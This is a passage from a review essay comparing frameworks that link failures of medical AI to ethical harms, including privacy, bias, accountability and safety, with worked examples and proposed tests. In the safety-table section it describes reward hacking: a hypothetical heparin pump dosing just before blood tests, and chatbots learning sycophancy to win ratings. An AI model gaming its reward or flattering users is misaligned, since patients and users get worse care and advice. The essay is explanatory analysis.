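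The review produces a grid with three types of concern (epistemic, normative and traceability) and six levels. Morley and colleagues then list 11 matters for policymakers to consider, such as which tasks to hand over to AI and how patients can seek redress, and label each with the grid cells it came from. The grid doesn't rank the cells, but one way to weigh them would be to ask the public. In 2019, British citizens' juries considered AI for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, and strongly favoured accuracy over explanation in both cases. Morley and colleagues caution that people may care more about explanations when a decision is less urgent.

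Anyone who used the grid as a complete checklist would miss some important problems. Morley and colleagues focused on concerns specific to AI, so they did not search for papers on privacy, consent, patient safety or evidence that tools work, which matter for all digital health products. Some of these topics still appear in the grid, for example as surveillance or excessive data sharing. But privacy was the most common concern in Gorelik and colleagues' later review, and a hospital has to protect patients from a leak whether or not the leak is specific to AI. Morley and colleagues also read only English-language papers and collected concerns others had already raised, so they could have missed problems with the newest systems.

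*The Ethics of AI in Health Care* (Morley and Floridi, 2024) updates the review and keeps its six levels. It describes epistemic concerns as flaws in the evidence for healthcare AI, and normative concerns as changes to the meaning of health and the practice of medicine. Traceability now refers to companies' opaque development of AI, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

Wubineh, Deriba and Gemeda (2026), in *Ethical concerns and strategies for implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare*, complain that research in this field often treats ethical concerns in isolation. A grid encourages this by putting connected problems in separate cells. In the heart-monitor example, inaccurate readings lead to bad advice, which leads to blame, which may lead to higher insurance premiums. The grid doesn't show that fixing the sensor might prevent all of these problems.

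### A table of safety problems

Challen and colleagues wrote for people responsible for clinical safety, so their table begins with how a system behaves. It borrows from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper in which Dario Amodei and colleagues described ways that machine-learning systems could cause accidents. Challen and colleagues added problems from clinical practice and sorted all of them by when they expected them to matter in medicine:

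| Expected in 2019 | Problem | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Distributional shift | A model of kidney injury gets worse as disease patterns change |
| | Insensitivity to impact | A model gets more moles right overall but misses some melanomas |
| | Black-box decisions | A flaw in an X-ray model comes to light only after long use |
| | Unsafe failure mode | A model reports a low risk although important data are missing |
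| Medium term | Automation complacency | A busy doctor stops considering alternatives once the AI agrees with her |
| | Reinforcement of outmoded practice | A model can't adapt when regulators withdraw a drug |
| | Self-fulfilling prediction | Patients with a poor forecast get only palliative care, which makes the forecast come true |
| Long term | Negative side effects | A ventilator keeps oxygen levels up but damages the lungs |
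| | Reward hacking | A drug pump learns to produce good test results instead of good treatment |
| | Unsafe exploration | A drug pump tries dangerously large doses to see whether they work faster |
| | Unscalable oversight | An insulin pump needs its user to report everything he eats |

An unsafe failure mode can lead to a patient being injured when routine data are missing from the record. If a patient's blood results have not arrived, a model may substitute typical values and report a 3% risk, which looks the same on the screen as one based on complete data. Challen and colleagues recommend that a model refuse to make a prediction when it lacks the necessary information or has low confidence.

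Models that learn from records are particularly prone to recommending outdated treatments. When a drug turns out to be dangerous, a programmer can delete it from a rule-based system the same day. But a model that learned to recommend the drug from ten years of prescriptions has no records from which to learn the replacement, because doctors have only just started prescribing it.

The reward-hacking example involves heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but causes bleeding if the dose is too high. A pump that learns by trial and error might earn a reward whenever a blood test shows the right level of clotting. It could then learn to give a burst of heparin just before each test. The test results would look excellent, but the patient could develop a clot between tests.

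Challen and colleagues called the four long-term problems "merely theoretical in medicine" in 2019. One of them, unscalable oversight, is now clearly a practical problem. Automated insulin pumps are in everyday use, and many still rely on users to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. Doctors who review AI-written notes have a similar burden. If checking each note took four minutes, a doctor who saw 25 patients a day would spend 100 minutes a day checking notes.

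Reward hacking has also become a practical problem, though in chatbots rather than drug pumps. One example is sycophancy, which can arise because a model in training can earn high ratings by agreeing with people instead of giving good advice. The chatbot learns this habit before release, whereas the imagined heparin pump learns while treating a patient.

AI agents make negative side effects a more immediate concern. An agent told to fill every empty appointment could leave a clinic with no room for emergencies. Unsafe exploration is still mostly theoretical, since medical models generally do not experiment on patients. Researchers who want a model to learn by trial and error can use old records or simulations.

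Most rows of the table describe a mechanism that could injure someone, so the links are causal, although several of the examples are hypothetical. The table covers only safety, leaving out inequality, consent and privacy. Challen and colleagues mention that systems which decide who gets care could perpetuate inequality, but they put that discussion outside the scope of their paper. A reader has to add a principle, such as the duty not to inflict harm, to connect a row to an ethical concern.

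### Finding the stage where a problem begins

Pipeline frameworks link ethical questions to the stages of building and using a model. Chen and colleagues use five stages: choosing a problem, collecting data, defining the outcome, developing the algorithm, and considering what happens after release. They illustrate these stages with the example of maternal deaths in the United States, where Black mothers die in childbirth at three times the rate of white mothers.

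Researchers have neglected maternal deaths, so there may be no model to help prevent them. If a team builds one, its data may be worse for Black women, 75% of whom give birth in hospitals that mainly serve Black patients and have higher complication rates than other hospitals. A general definition of maternal complications might leave out fibroids, which Chen and colleagues link to Black mothers in particular. The algorithm may treat wealth as a sign of lower risk, even though Black mothers in Brooklyn's richest neighbourhoods have worse outcomes than white, Hispanic and Asian mothers in its poorest. Once the model is released, a hospital may use its scores to set policies that further disadvantage Black women.

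Choosing a problem is an unusual stage to include, because the injustice can occur before anyone has written code. Sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients, and cystic fibrosis, which is more common in white patients, are genetic diseases of similar severity. The main US funder of medical research spends 3.4 times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis. Testing a finished model could not detect this kind of injustice, because it affects patients for whom nobody built a model.

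Chen and colleagues focus on justice between groups and leave consent and privacy to other reviews. Their mapping is most useful for asking questions while a team can still change its plans.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, try to identify which remedy suits which problem. They first named six sources of harm, and the 2021 version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, added learning bias. Most of the medical examples in this table are cases from earlier sections, placed in their categories:

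| Source of harm | Where it arises | Medical example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world that the data describe | Doctors were slower to admit people from a poor area to intensive care | Predict who would deteriorate without intensive care |
| Representation bias | Sampling | Few women in the data for a kidney model | Add records of women |
| Measurement bias | Choosing and recording inputs and labels | Cost stands in for need | Use a label closer to health |
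| Aggregation bias | Training | One model for all diabetes patients, although a standard blood-sugar test varies with ethnicity and sex | Let the model account for the differences |
| Learning bias | Training | A model minimises total error at the expense of a small group | Change what training rewards |
| Evaluation bias | Testing | A test set contains few dark-skinned patients | Test each group separately |
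| Deployment bias | Use | Doctors use a score meant to prompt a conversation as a reason to withhold treatment | Change the display or the rules for using it |

To explain why remedies fail, Suresh and Guttag describe the pipeline as a series of functions. Sampling, s, selects some people from the population. Measurement turns their true characteristics into recorded inputs (r) and their true outcomes into recorded labels (t). Training then produces a model. After release, a further function, h, combines the model's output with whatever else the doctor knows:

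decision = h(model's output, other information)

In their example, a researcher's model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague tries the same fix on a model that underrates women who apply for jobs, but adding records of women changes nothing. The researcher's problem was in s, so better sampling solved it. Her colleague's problem was in t, because the labels were ratings by people who underrated women, and the new records came with the same kind of ratings.

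The heart-attack model could have had the second problem too. If doctors had diagnosed only 60% of the women's heart attacks, adding more records with the same missed diagnoses would have made the model's estimates more precise but still wrong.

This is the clearest causal claim in any of the mappings because it predicts that one change will help and another won't. Accounting for differences between groups can improve a model, but it needs care, since the discredited adjustment to Black patients' kidney results was also meant to account for such differences. Suresh and Guttag also accept that their categories overlap. The kidney model had few women in its data and a training method that gave them little weight, so a developer might need to change both.

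Following other researchers, Suresh and Guttag divide harms into allocative harms, in which people lose resources or opportunities, and representational harms, in which a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group. Neither category quite covers the harm to a patient whose records leak or who never learns that a model scored them.

### Clinical, technical and socio-ethical risks

In *Risk of AI in Healthcare* (2023), Muley, Muzumdar and colleagues reviewed 39 articles from 2018 to 2023 and sorted the concerns these raised into clinical, technical and socio-ethical risks. They class injury from AI errors as a clinical risk and attribute the errors to noisy data, differences between the training data and the patients, and unexpected changes in the setting.

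The technical group contains misuse, bias, privacy and security, lack of transparency, and obstacles to adoption. This grouping is odd because bias and privacy are among the main ethical concerns about medical AI, and misuse can involve a tool that works perfectly. If a patient follows wrong advice from an untested app, the problem could count as a clinical risk because the output was wrong, or as a technical one because the patient misused the app. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from a group's name where a problem starts or what sort of harm it does.

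Muley and colleagues also propose remedies for the risks. For misuse, they suggest involving clinicians and patients in design, teaching people how to use the tools, and regulating health apps more closely. Their scheme is meant mainly to help researchers navigate the literature, so the boundaries between its categories matter less, but a hospital investigating an injury would need a framework that traces causes.

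### Z-Inspection and the emergency calls in Copenhagen

In Z-Inspection, a team of experts examines one AI system where people use it. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau et al., 2021) applies the procedure to a tool that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The city's dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. When they miss one, they can't tell the caller to start chest compressions, which keep blood flowing until the ambulance arrives. The tool went into use in autumn 2020.

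In the set-up phase, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, recruit the team and decide what the inspection will cover. The Copenhagen team included doctors, engineers, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and patient representatives.

The assessment phase begins with scenarios describing who uses the system and what could happen. Team members then describe possible problems in their own words. In a hypothetical case, one member might suspect that the tool misses more cardiac arrests when callers speak poor Danish. Another might point out that its developers trained it on recordings of calls from 2014, and ask whether the callers would have agreed to that. A third might worry that a more sensitive tool would send ambulances to people who don't need them. These examples show why the team starts without a fixed list. The trade-off between missed arrests and unnecessary ambulances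 is a tension, where improving one thing makes another worse.

Next, the team translates the problems into the language of the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines contain four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They also set seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
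- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

The problem with callers who speak poor Danish would come under fairness and, because it concerns accuracy, also under robustness. The use of old recordings would come under privacy. To agree on the labels, experts from different fields have to discuss what they mean. The team then checks whether the suspected problems are real, for instance by comparing results for different callers, and may repeat the whole process.

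In the final phase, called resolve, the team makes recommendations and can arrange continued monitoring. The 2021 paper describes an inspection that was still under way, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an assessment of the tool.

Examining a single ethical concern can take a lot of work. *To explain or not to explain?* describes four online workshops, with 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants, about whether a tool that alerts dispatchers should explain its alerts. The participants considered the technology, the people using it and its role in the decision. An explanation that would help a surgeon plan an operation might only delay a dispatcher, who has seconds to act.

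Z-Inspection can also start before a product exists. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) used it on software from Seoul National University that shows which genes contribute to a person's estimated risk of type 2 diabetes. They divided the seven requirements into more specific ones, such as avoiding unfair bias and giving patients a means of redress, and added a human-rights assessment from the Council of Europe. The developers trained and tested the software on East Asian populations. A team that learns this at the design stage can limit the software's use or seek other data before anyone with different ancestry gets a misleading score.

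The procedure's main strength is that it can find problems nobody has listed, including wrongs that involve no error. However, its results depend heavily on who takes part, and it needs far more expert time than a small hospital could give to every product. Zicari and colleagues describe the experts as independent, but they inspected the tool jointly with the team behind it, whose members are also co-authors of the paper. That team knows the system best and has the most to lose from a bad result.

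Zicari and colleagues object that the EU guidelines don't explain what terms such as fairness mean in a particular setting and mostly offer a static checklist. *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of four ethicists in the 52-member group that wrote the guidelines, who called them "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague". Vague requirements make it easy to classify any problem under one of them but hard to tell whether a system has met them.

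*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) recommends such inspections as preparation for complying with the Act, partly because they reveal tensions that a tick-box exercise would hide. This is a sensible use of them, as long as nobody treats a completed inspection as proof that a system is legal or safe.

### FUTURE-AI: from principles to practice

FUTURE-AI, an international guideline that Karim Lekadir and colleagues published in 2025, goes in the opposite direction, starting with six principles whose initials form its name: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. It lists 30 practices under these principles and some general headings, for developers and others to follow from design through to monitoring after release.

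Universality, for example, means that a tool should work outside the place where its developers built it. The corresponding practices include testing it on outside data and at the hospital that plans to use it. Such tests would have caught the hip-fracture detector's problem at Stanford. Traceability here means keeping records and monitoring the system. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the same word for the problem that these practices address, so someone comparing the two lists could easily misread it.

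FUTURE-AI's list of 30 practices is easier to act on than a list of concerns, and *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 guide to the law for healthcare facilities, has already used FUTURE-AI as a benchmark for trustworthy AI. But the list is based on the assumption that the practices prevent harm. It doesn't show which failure each one prevents or how often, so it gives limited help to a hospital that can adopt only ten of them. A developer could also follow every practice on fairness and still have to decide whether equal error rates or calibration matters more.

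### Choosing between the mappings

The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need shows how much the choice of mapping matters. Mittelstadt and colleagues' map would place it under unfair outcomes, which identifies the moral problem but not its cause. Challen and colleagues' table has no row that clearly fits. Chen and colleagues would locate the mistake in the definition of the outcome, and Suresh and Guttag would call it measurement bias and predict that more data would not help. A developer trying to fix the algorithm would learn most from these two pipeline mappings.

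They would help the man with heart failure much less, because there may be no faulty stage in his case. Z-Inspection could record his doctors' silence about the score under transparency or human agency. In general, the mappings with the clearest causal links deal mainly with errors and unequal results, while those that cover consent and privacy mostly classify concerns. A hospital that wants to prevent both kinds of problem will need at least one mapping of each type.

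| Mapping | Starting point | End point | Type of link | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelstadt and colleagues | What algorithms do with data | Six ethical concerns and their consequences | Mostly classification, with some causal links | Researchers in the ethics of algorithms |
| Morley and colleagues | Published concerns about AI in health care | A grid of concerns at six levels, and 11 matters for policy | Classification | Policymakers and regulators |
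| Challen and colleagues | How a system behaves | Dangers to patients | Causal, though some examples are hypothetical | Clinical safety staff and AI researchers |
| Chen and colleagues | Five stages of development | Injustice between groups | Partly causal | Developers and researchers |
| Suresh and Guttag | Seven sources of harm in the pipeline | Unequal or degrading treatment, and suitable remedies | Causal | Developers, and outsiders who question a system |
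| Muley and colleagues | Published risks | Clinical, technical and socio-ethical groups | Classification | Healthcare researchers |
| Z-Inspection | One system in its setting | Tensions, EU requirements and recommendations | Causal where the team tests a problem; the EU labels only classify | Teams of experts working with developers or hospitals |
| FUTURE-AI | Six principles | 30 practices | Assumes that the practices prevent harm | Developers, hospitals and regulators |

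## Evidence for and against the proposed mappings

Most of the evidence for these mappings comes from asking people which harms they expect or worry about. Their answers can show that a link between a failure and a harm is plausible, but not that the failure causes the harm or that fixing it would protect anyone. Applying a mapping to new examples is also a weak test. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (2023) applies all seven of Suresh and Guttag's sources of harm to data people collect about themselves, such as fitness tracker data. This shows that the categories help sort problems, but not that they predict which remedies will work.

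### Students' judgements about biased diagnosis

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali tried to link particular biases to particular harms. They used ChatGPT to help write a short scenario about AI diagnosis for each of five biases. They then asked what harm each bias would do to a patient, a marginalised group of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution.

The judges were 251 students at two European universities, most of them aged 18 to 25 and studying technical subjects, mainly computer science. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios, some about diagnosis and some about hiring, and chose up to two harms from a list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. These are some of the results for diagnosis:

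| Bias | Problem in the scenario | Chose worse health for the patient | Chose stereotyping of the patient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some patients are scarce in the data | 60% | 67% |
| Measurement | The model uses a poor stand-in for what matters | 63% | 79% |
| Algorithmic | The model is too simple | 80% | 67% |
| Evaluation | The tests do not reflect real use | 56% | 6% |
| Deployment | Staff use the model for a job it was not designed for | 47% | 42% |

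For measurement bias, 63% also thought the system would deny members of the group the chance to define their own identity. Worse health and wellbeing was again a common choice for developers and institutions. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as strain on developers and damage to an institution's reputation.

The 80% figure represents 12 of 15 responses, not a patient's chance of injury. With so few responses, the share among similar students could be as low as about 55% or as high as about 93%. Worse health also does little to distinguish algorithmic bias from the other biases, because it was the most commonly chosen harm to patients under every bias, tied with lost opportunities under evaluation bias. When the researchers looked for harms that people chose unusually often under one bias, alienation stood out for algorithmic bias, with 40% choosing it.

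For patient groups, the harms that respondents chose differed clearly between biases (p = 0.001). If the bias made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 1,000 studies. The evidence was weaker for individual patients (p = 0.072) and weaker still for developers (p = 0.125) and institutions (p = 0.63). The researchers counted the result for individual patients as significant because they had set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. They describe results near that threshold as tentative, partly because scenarios averaged only about 16 responses, which left very few for many combinations of bias and harm. They also tested 45 combinations for patients without correcting for the number of tests. Four passed, compared with about two expected by chance.

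Each bias also had only one diagnosis scenario, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. In the algorithmic bias scenario, a model might classify a pregnant woman with slightly high blood pressure as low-risk, although her condition could be dangerous. In the evaluation bias scenario, a model missed tooth decay on X-rays from older machines. More people may have chosen worse health in the first scenario because a dangerous pregnancy is worse than a cavity. Few people may have chosen stereotyping in the dental scenario because it was about clinics with old equipment, not about a social group.

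The scenarios also included part of the answer. One described clinics that let a chatbot decide who gets therapy and mentioned the resulting misdiagnoses and delays, so anyone who chose worse health was mostly repeating the scenario. A better experiment would use several scenarios for each bias, keep the disease the same and leave out what happened to the patient.

Tantalaki and colleagues present the links as perceptions, not causes. Developers could still use them as an early list of worries to investigate, especially if they asked patients and clinicians as well as students. In the hiring scenarios, the same five biases made people think mainly of lost opportunities for job applicants, so developers would need a separate list for each use of AI.

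### What physicians worry about

In *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) started from interviews with 36 Chinese experts, 20 of them clinicians, rather than from an existing list of risks. They used 30 of the interviews to develop categories of ethical risk. The other six, held back as a check, produced no new categories. The final 15 subcategories fall into five groups: physiological, psychological, data and privacy, social, and economic and sustainability risks.

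In the summer of 2024, the team surveyed 600 physicians in 19 provinces. Some of the statements and the shares who agreed with them were:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Commercial use of patient data infringes patients' rights | 76.0% |
| Misdiagnosis by AI leaves accountability unclear | 75.7% |
| Stored patient data may leak | 72.8% |
| Uncertainty about AI raises doubts among patients and families | 72.3% |
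| Flawed algorithms cause bias in care | 54.7% |
| Treatment errors by AI endanger lives | 52.2% |
| Diagnostic errors by AI delay treatment | 51.3% |
| Medical waste from AI harms the environment | 38.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that physicians are most concerned about privacy, accountability and patients' trust. But the survey measured agreement with statements, not how serious physicians thought each risk was. A physician could think a data leak more likely than a death caused by AI, and still consider the death far worse. A hospital that used the table to set its priorities might therefore spend too little on preventing wrong treatment.

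The survey also found that physicians with specialised AI training were more likely to see some risks, including a loss of autonomy and unclear liability. Training may have made them more aware of these risks, or physicians who were already worried may have sought it out. Some of the other estimates look wrong. For example, physicians with up to 15 years' experience are estimated to score 2.7 points higher on diagnostic errors than more experienced physicians, which is an implausibly large difference on a five-point scale.

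The physician study supports a list of concerns more than a mapping from technical failures to ethical harms. It attributes misdiagnosis to biased algorithms, limited data and malfunctions, but does not test whether any of these leads to a particular harm. The sample also included no patients, who might have ranked consent higher.

A larger poll has similar limits. In *Seven deadly sins in artificial intelligence for digital medicine*, Müller, Patel and colleagues (2026) identified seven kinds of failure from research and official guidance, then asked 914 people in 143 countries whether they agreed that each was a problem. About 85% fully agreed about blind trust in AI, 69% about optimising for the wrong targets and 54% about overregulation. The researchers note that respondents were reacting to ready-made statements and might not have come up with the same problems themselves. A few respondents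 complained that the wording was leading. Several from sub-Saharan Africa and other underserved regions said that patients with no doctor may be harmed by not having AI, a concern the list barely covers.

### One algorithm, three classifications

People who agree with a general statement about AI may still classify a real case differently. The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need is a good test, because researchers know a lot about what went wrong and what helped. The table shows how it might fit into Mittelstadt and colleagues' six ethical concerns, Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm and the seven sins:

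| Framework | Possible categories | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|
| Six ethical concerns | Misguided evidence, unfair outcomes or both | Nothing specific |
| Seven sources of harm | Measurement bias, historical bias and perhaps deployment bias | Change the label, improve access to care, or stop using the score to judge need |
| Seven sins | Wrong targets, and perhaps self-referential evaluation | Optimise for several goals and test against outside measures |

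When applying the six concerns, it is hard to decide whether the evidence was misguided. One reasonable reading is that the evidence was sound and only the outcome was unfair, since the spending records were accurate and predicted future spending well. Another is that the same records were misleading, since the hospital wanted to know about illness rather than spending.

Using spending as a stand-in for need most obviously fits Suresh and Guttag's category of measurement bias. They give a similar example, in which the pain medication a doctor prescribed is used as a stand-in for the patient's pain. But less money was spent on Black patients partly because they had worse access to care, which suggests historical bias. If the developer had sold the algorithm only for predicting costs, and the hospital had decided to use it to find the sickest patients, that would be deployment bias. The choice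 of category affects who has to act, because the developer can change the label, but only the hospital can stop using the score for the wrong purpose.

Müller and colleagues would probably call the problem a wrong target, since they warn that a system can work as designed and still fail its users when its measure of success is poor. They recommend optimising for several goals at once. The manufacturer's change seems to support this, because a label combining health with cost greatly reduced the bias. However, the change also fits Suresh and Guttag's advice to choose a better label, so it doesn't show which framework is right.

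Obermeyer and colleagues' own models are more informative, because the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled when the model predicted the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost. That model still had a single goal, so a better label was enough for a large improvement. This slightly favours measurement bias as the diagnosis, although a model with several goals might do even better.

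Disagreements like this would matter if hospitals reported failures to a shared database. One hospital might file the algorithm under bad data and another under misuse, so the totals would partly depend on who filled in the form. Before relying on such a database, researchers should ask several teams to classify the same cases and measure how often they agree.

### Tangled causes and circular definitions

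A table that pairs each failure with one harm oversimplifies the causes. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* links opacity to undetected errors, worse results for marginalised groups, loss of informed consent and damage to patients' trust. A harm can also require several causes acting together. Challen and colleagues describe a usually reliable model that is given a case unlike its training data and reports a low risk of cancer with high confidence. A busy doctor accepts the result and stops considering alternatives. The patient's cancer goes undiagnosed because of both distribution shift and automation complacency.

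The failures also overlap. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* lists biased training data as one possible cause of distribution shift. If a public hospital used a model trained only on patients from one private hospital, one team could record the problem as biased training data and another as distribution shift.

Defenders of mapping can answer that causes and effects need not match one to one. Smoking causes several diseases, and lung cancer has causes other than smoking, but the link between smoking and lung cancer is still real and useful to know. A mapping can show such connections if it is drawn as a network or a fault tree.

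Even a good network cannot always show what share of the harm each failure caused. Suppose ten missed cancers each required both a wrong output and a doctor who didn't question it. Fixing the model would have prevented all ten, and so would better checking by doctors, so 100% of the cases can be attributed to each failure. A hospital should therefore compare how many injuries each remedy would prevent and what it would cost, instead of trying to calculate these shares.

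Circular definitions are a more serious problem because they can make a link true whatever the evidence. "Bias" can mean a measurable gap in the data or an unfair result. If a researcher calls a model biased because it treats women unfairly, her claim that bias leads to unfair treatment is true by definition.

Some of Suresh and Guttag's definitions have this problem. They define representation bias as a group being under-represented in the data and the model then working less well for that group. By this definition, a model trained on data from few women but as accurate for women as for men has no representation bias, so no experiment could find representation bias without worse performance. They also call historical bias "a normative concern with the state of the world", so identifying it already involves a moral judgement.

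The solution is to describe the fault without mentioning its effects. For example, "Women made up 6% of the training records" describes only the data. Researchers can then test separately whether the model misses more kidney injuries in women. Whether a difference is unjust depends on further facts, such as whether the developer could have avoided it, and on a moral principle. Separating these steps lengthens the mapping but makes each link a claim that could turn out to be false.

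### Wrongs without faults, and principles in conflict

A mapping that traces every ethical problem to a technical failure will miss people wronged by accurate systems. One example is the man with heart failure whose doctors never told him about his risk score. The statement that most physicians agreed with describes another, since a company can sell patients' data even when its software works properly.

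It seems better to keep a narrow meaning of "failure" and add a separate list of practices, such as secrecy and the sale of data, that can wrong patients however well the model performs. A broader meaning would cover the man's case, because if a system is supposed to respect patients' rights, then keeping the score secret is a failure of the whole system, including its staff and rules. But every wrong would then count as a failure, which would make the mapping trivial, and engineers might look for a fault in a model that works perfectly.

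Mappings that end in broad principles have another weakness. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argued that such principles work better in medicine than in AI development. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, their profession has spent a long time working out what its principles require in practice, and they answer to courts and professional bodies. AI developers mostly lack this shared aim, experience and accountability, so they can all endorse fairness while disagreeing about what it requires.

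A hospital may want to record patients' ethnicity to check whether a model works equally well for everyone, but some patients may not want to give this information because they fear misuse. A mapping can link missing data to unequal care, and data collection to a loss of privacy. Both links may be correct, but they don't show whether the hospital should collect the data.

A defender could reply that a mapping only has to reveal the conflict while the hospital can still act on it. The hospital might ask patients for permission, store the information separately and use it only for testing. Its ethics committee could record why it approved this and follow the same reasoning in later cases, which is roughly how medicine made its principles more specific. Medical AI also has an advantage over other AI because the doctors who use it already have duties to patients. The companies that build it often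 do not have the same duties, so Mittelstadt's objection still applies to them.

### Possible harms and likely harms

None of the proposed mappings gives the probability of each harm, so even a correct one may give a hospital little help in deciding what to fix first. Suppose a hospital knows of two flaws in its models. The first gives a wrong output for 10% of patients, but staff act on 5% of those outputs, and 2% of the patients affected are injured. The second gives a wrong output for 0.5% of patients but is much harder to spot, so staff act on 60% of those outputs, and 20% of the patients affected are injured. The first flaw therefore injures 1 in 10,000 patients, while the second injures 6 in 10,000.

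first flaw: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 injury per 10,000 patients

second flaw: 0.005 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 6 injuries per 10,000 patients

The second flaw occurs one-twentieth as often but injures six times as many people. A table that listed both under "wrong output leads to injury" would hide this difference. Counts of how often people choose a harm from a list, as in ECHO, or how often writers mention a concern, as in the review of 58 sources on medical agents, would not show it either.

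In defence of the mappings, no general table could supply these figures, because they depend on the hospital's patients, its staff and how the model fits into their work. The same flaw might injure nobody in a hospital where a radiologist checks every scan. A hospital can still use a mapping to identify which three numbers it needs, then estimate them through an audit.

### How to test a mapping

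Since Suresh and Guttag's framework predicts which remedy will work, researchers could test it by giving two flawed models the same two remedies. One model would learn to predict kidney injury from records that include few women. The other would learn from plenty of women's records, but doctors would have missed many of the women's kidney injuries, so the labels would be wrong. The framework predicts these results:

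| | Add more of the same kind of women's records | Correct the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model with few women in its data | Misses fewer injuries in women | Little change |
| Model with wrong labels for women | Little change | Misses fewer injuries in women |

The researchers could create both flaws in copies of old records, so no patient would be at risk. They would need a reliable way to find the missed injuries, such as rechecking blood results. Separate teams should diagnose the flaws without knowing how the researchers made them. If the teams could not tell the two models apart, the framework would be of little practical use even if its predictions were right.

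Those teams would need both engineers and ethicists, who seldom engage with each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, not limited to medicine, and found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field.

The experiment on old records would show whether a flaw causes errors, but not whether those errors harm anyone. To find out whether doctors act on the errors, researchers could give doctors written cases and randomly assign each doctor to see advice from either the flawed model or the repaired one. If the doctors caught nearly all of the flawed model's extra errors, the link to harm would be weak in that setting.

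Testing the effect on patients is harder, because it would be wrong to give them a worse model just for an experiment. But if a hospital group discovered that a model it already used was flawed, and it couldn't update every hospital at once, it could update them in random order. Researchers would compare hospitals that had the repaired model with those still waiting, and record for women and men how long patients stayed on drugs that damage the kidneys and how many lost kidney function. If the hospitals could all update immediately, they should do so and give up the experiment.

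Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of women with kidney injury stay on a harmful drug too long, and the repaired model reduces this to 15%. Researchers would need about 900 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the outcome were a severe injury whose rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 in each. Randomising whole hospitals instead of individual patients would increase both numbers.

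A trial like this could show that repairing the model protects women's kidneys, and roughly how many women it protects. Whether the hospital had wronged the women assessed with the old model would still depend on what it knew and what it owed them. For the man with heart failure, a trial could test whether telling patients about their scores changes their decisions or their trust in doctors. Even if it changed neither, he could still say that his doctors should have told him about his score.
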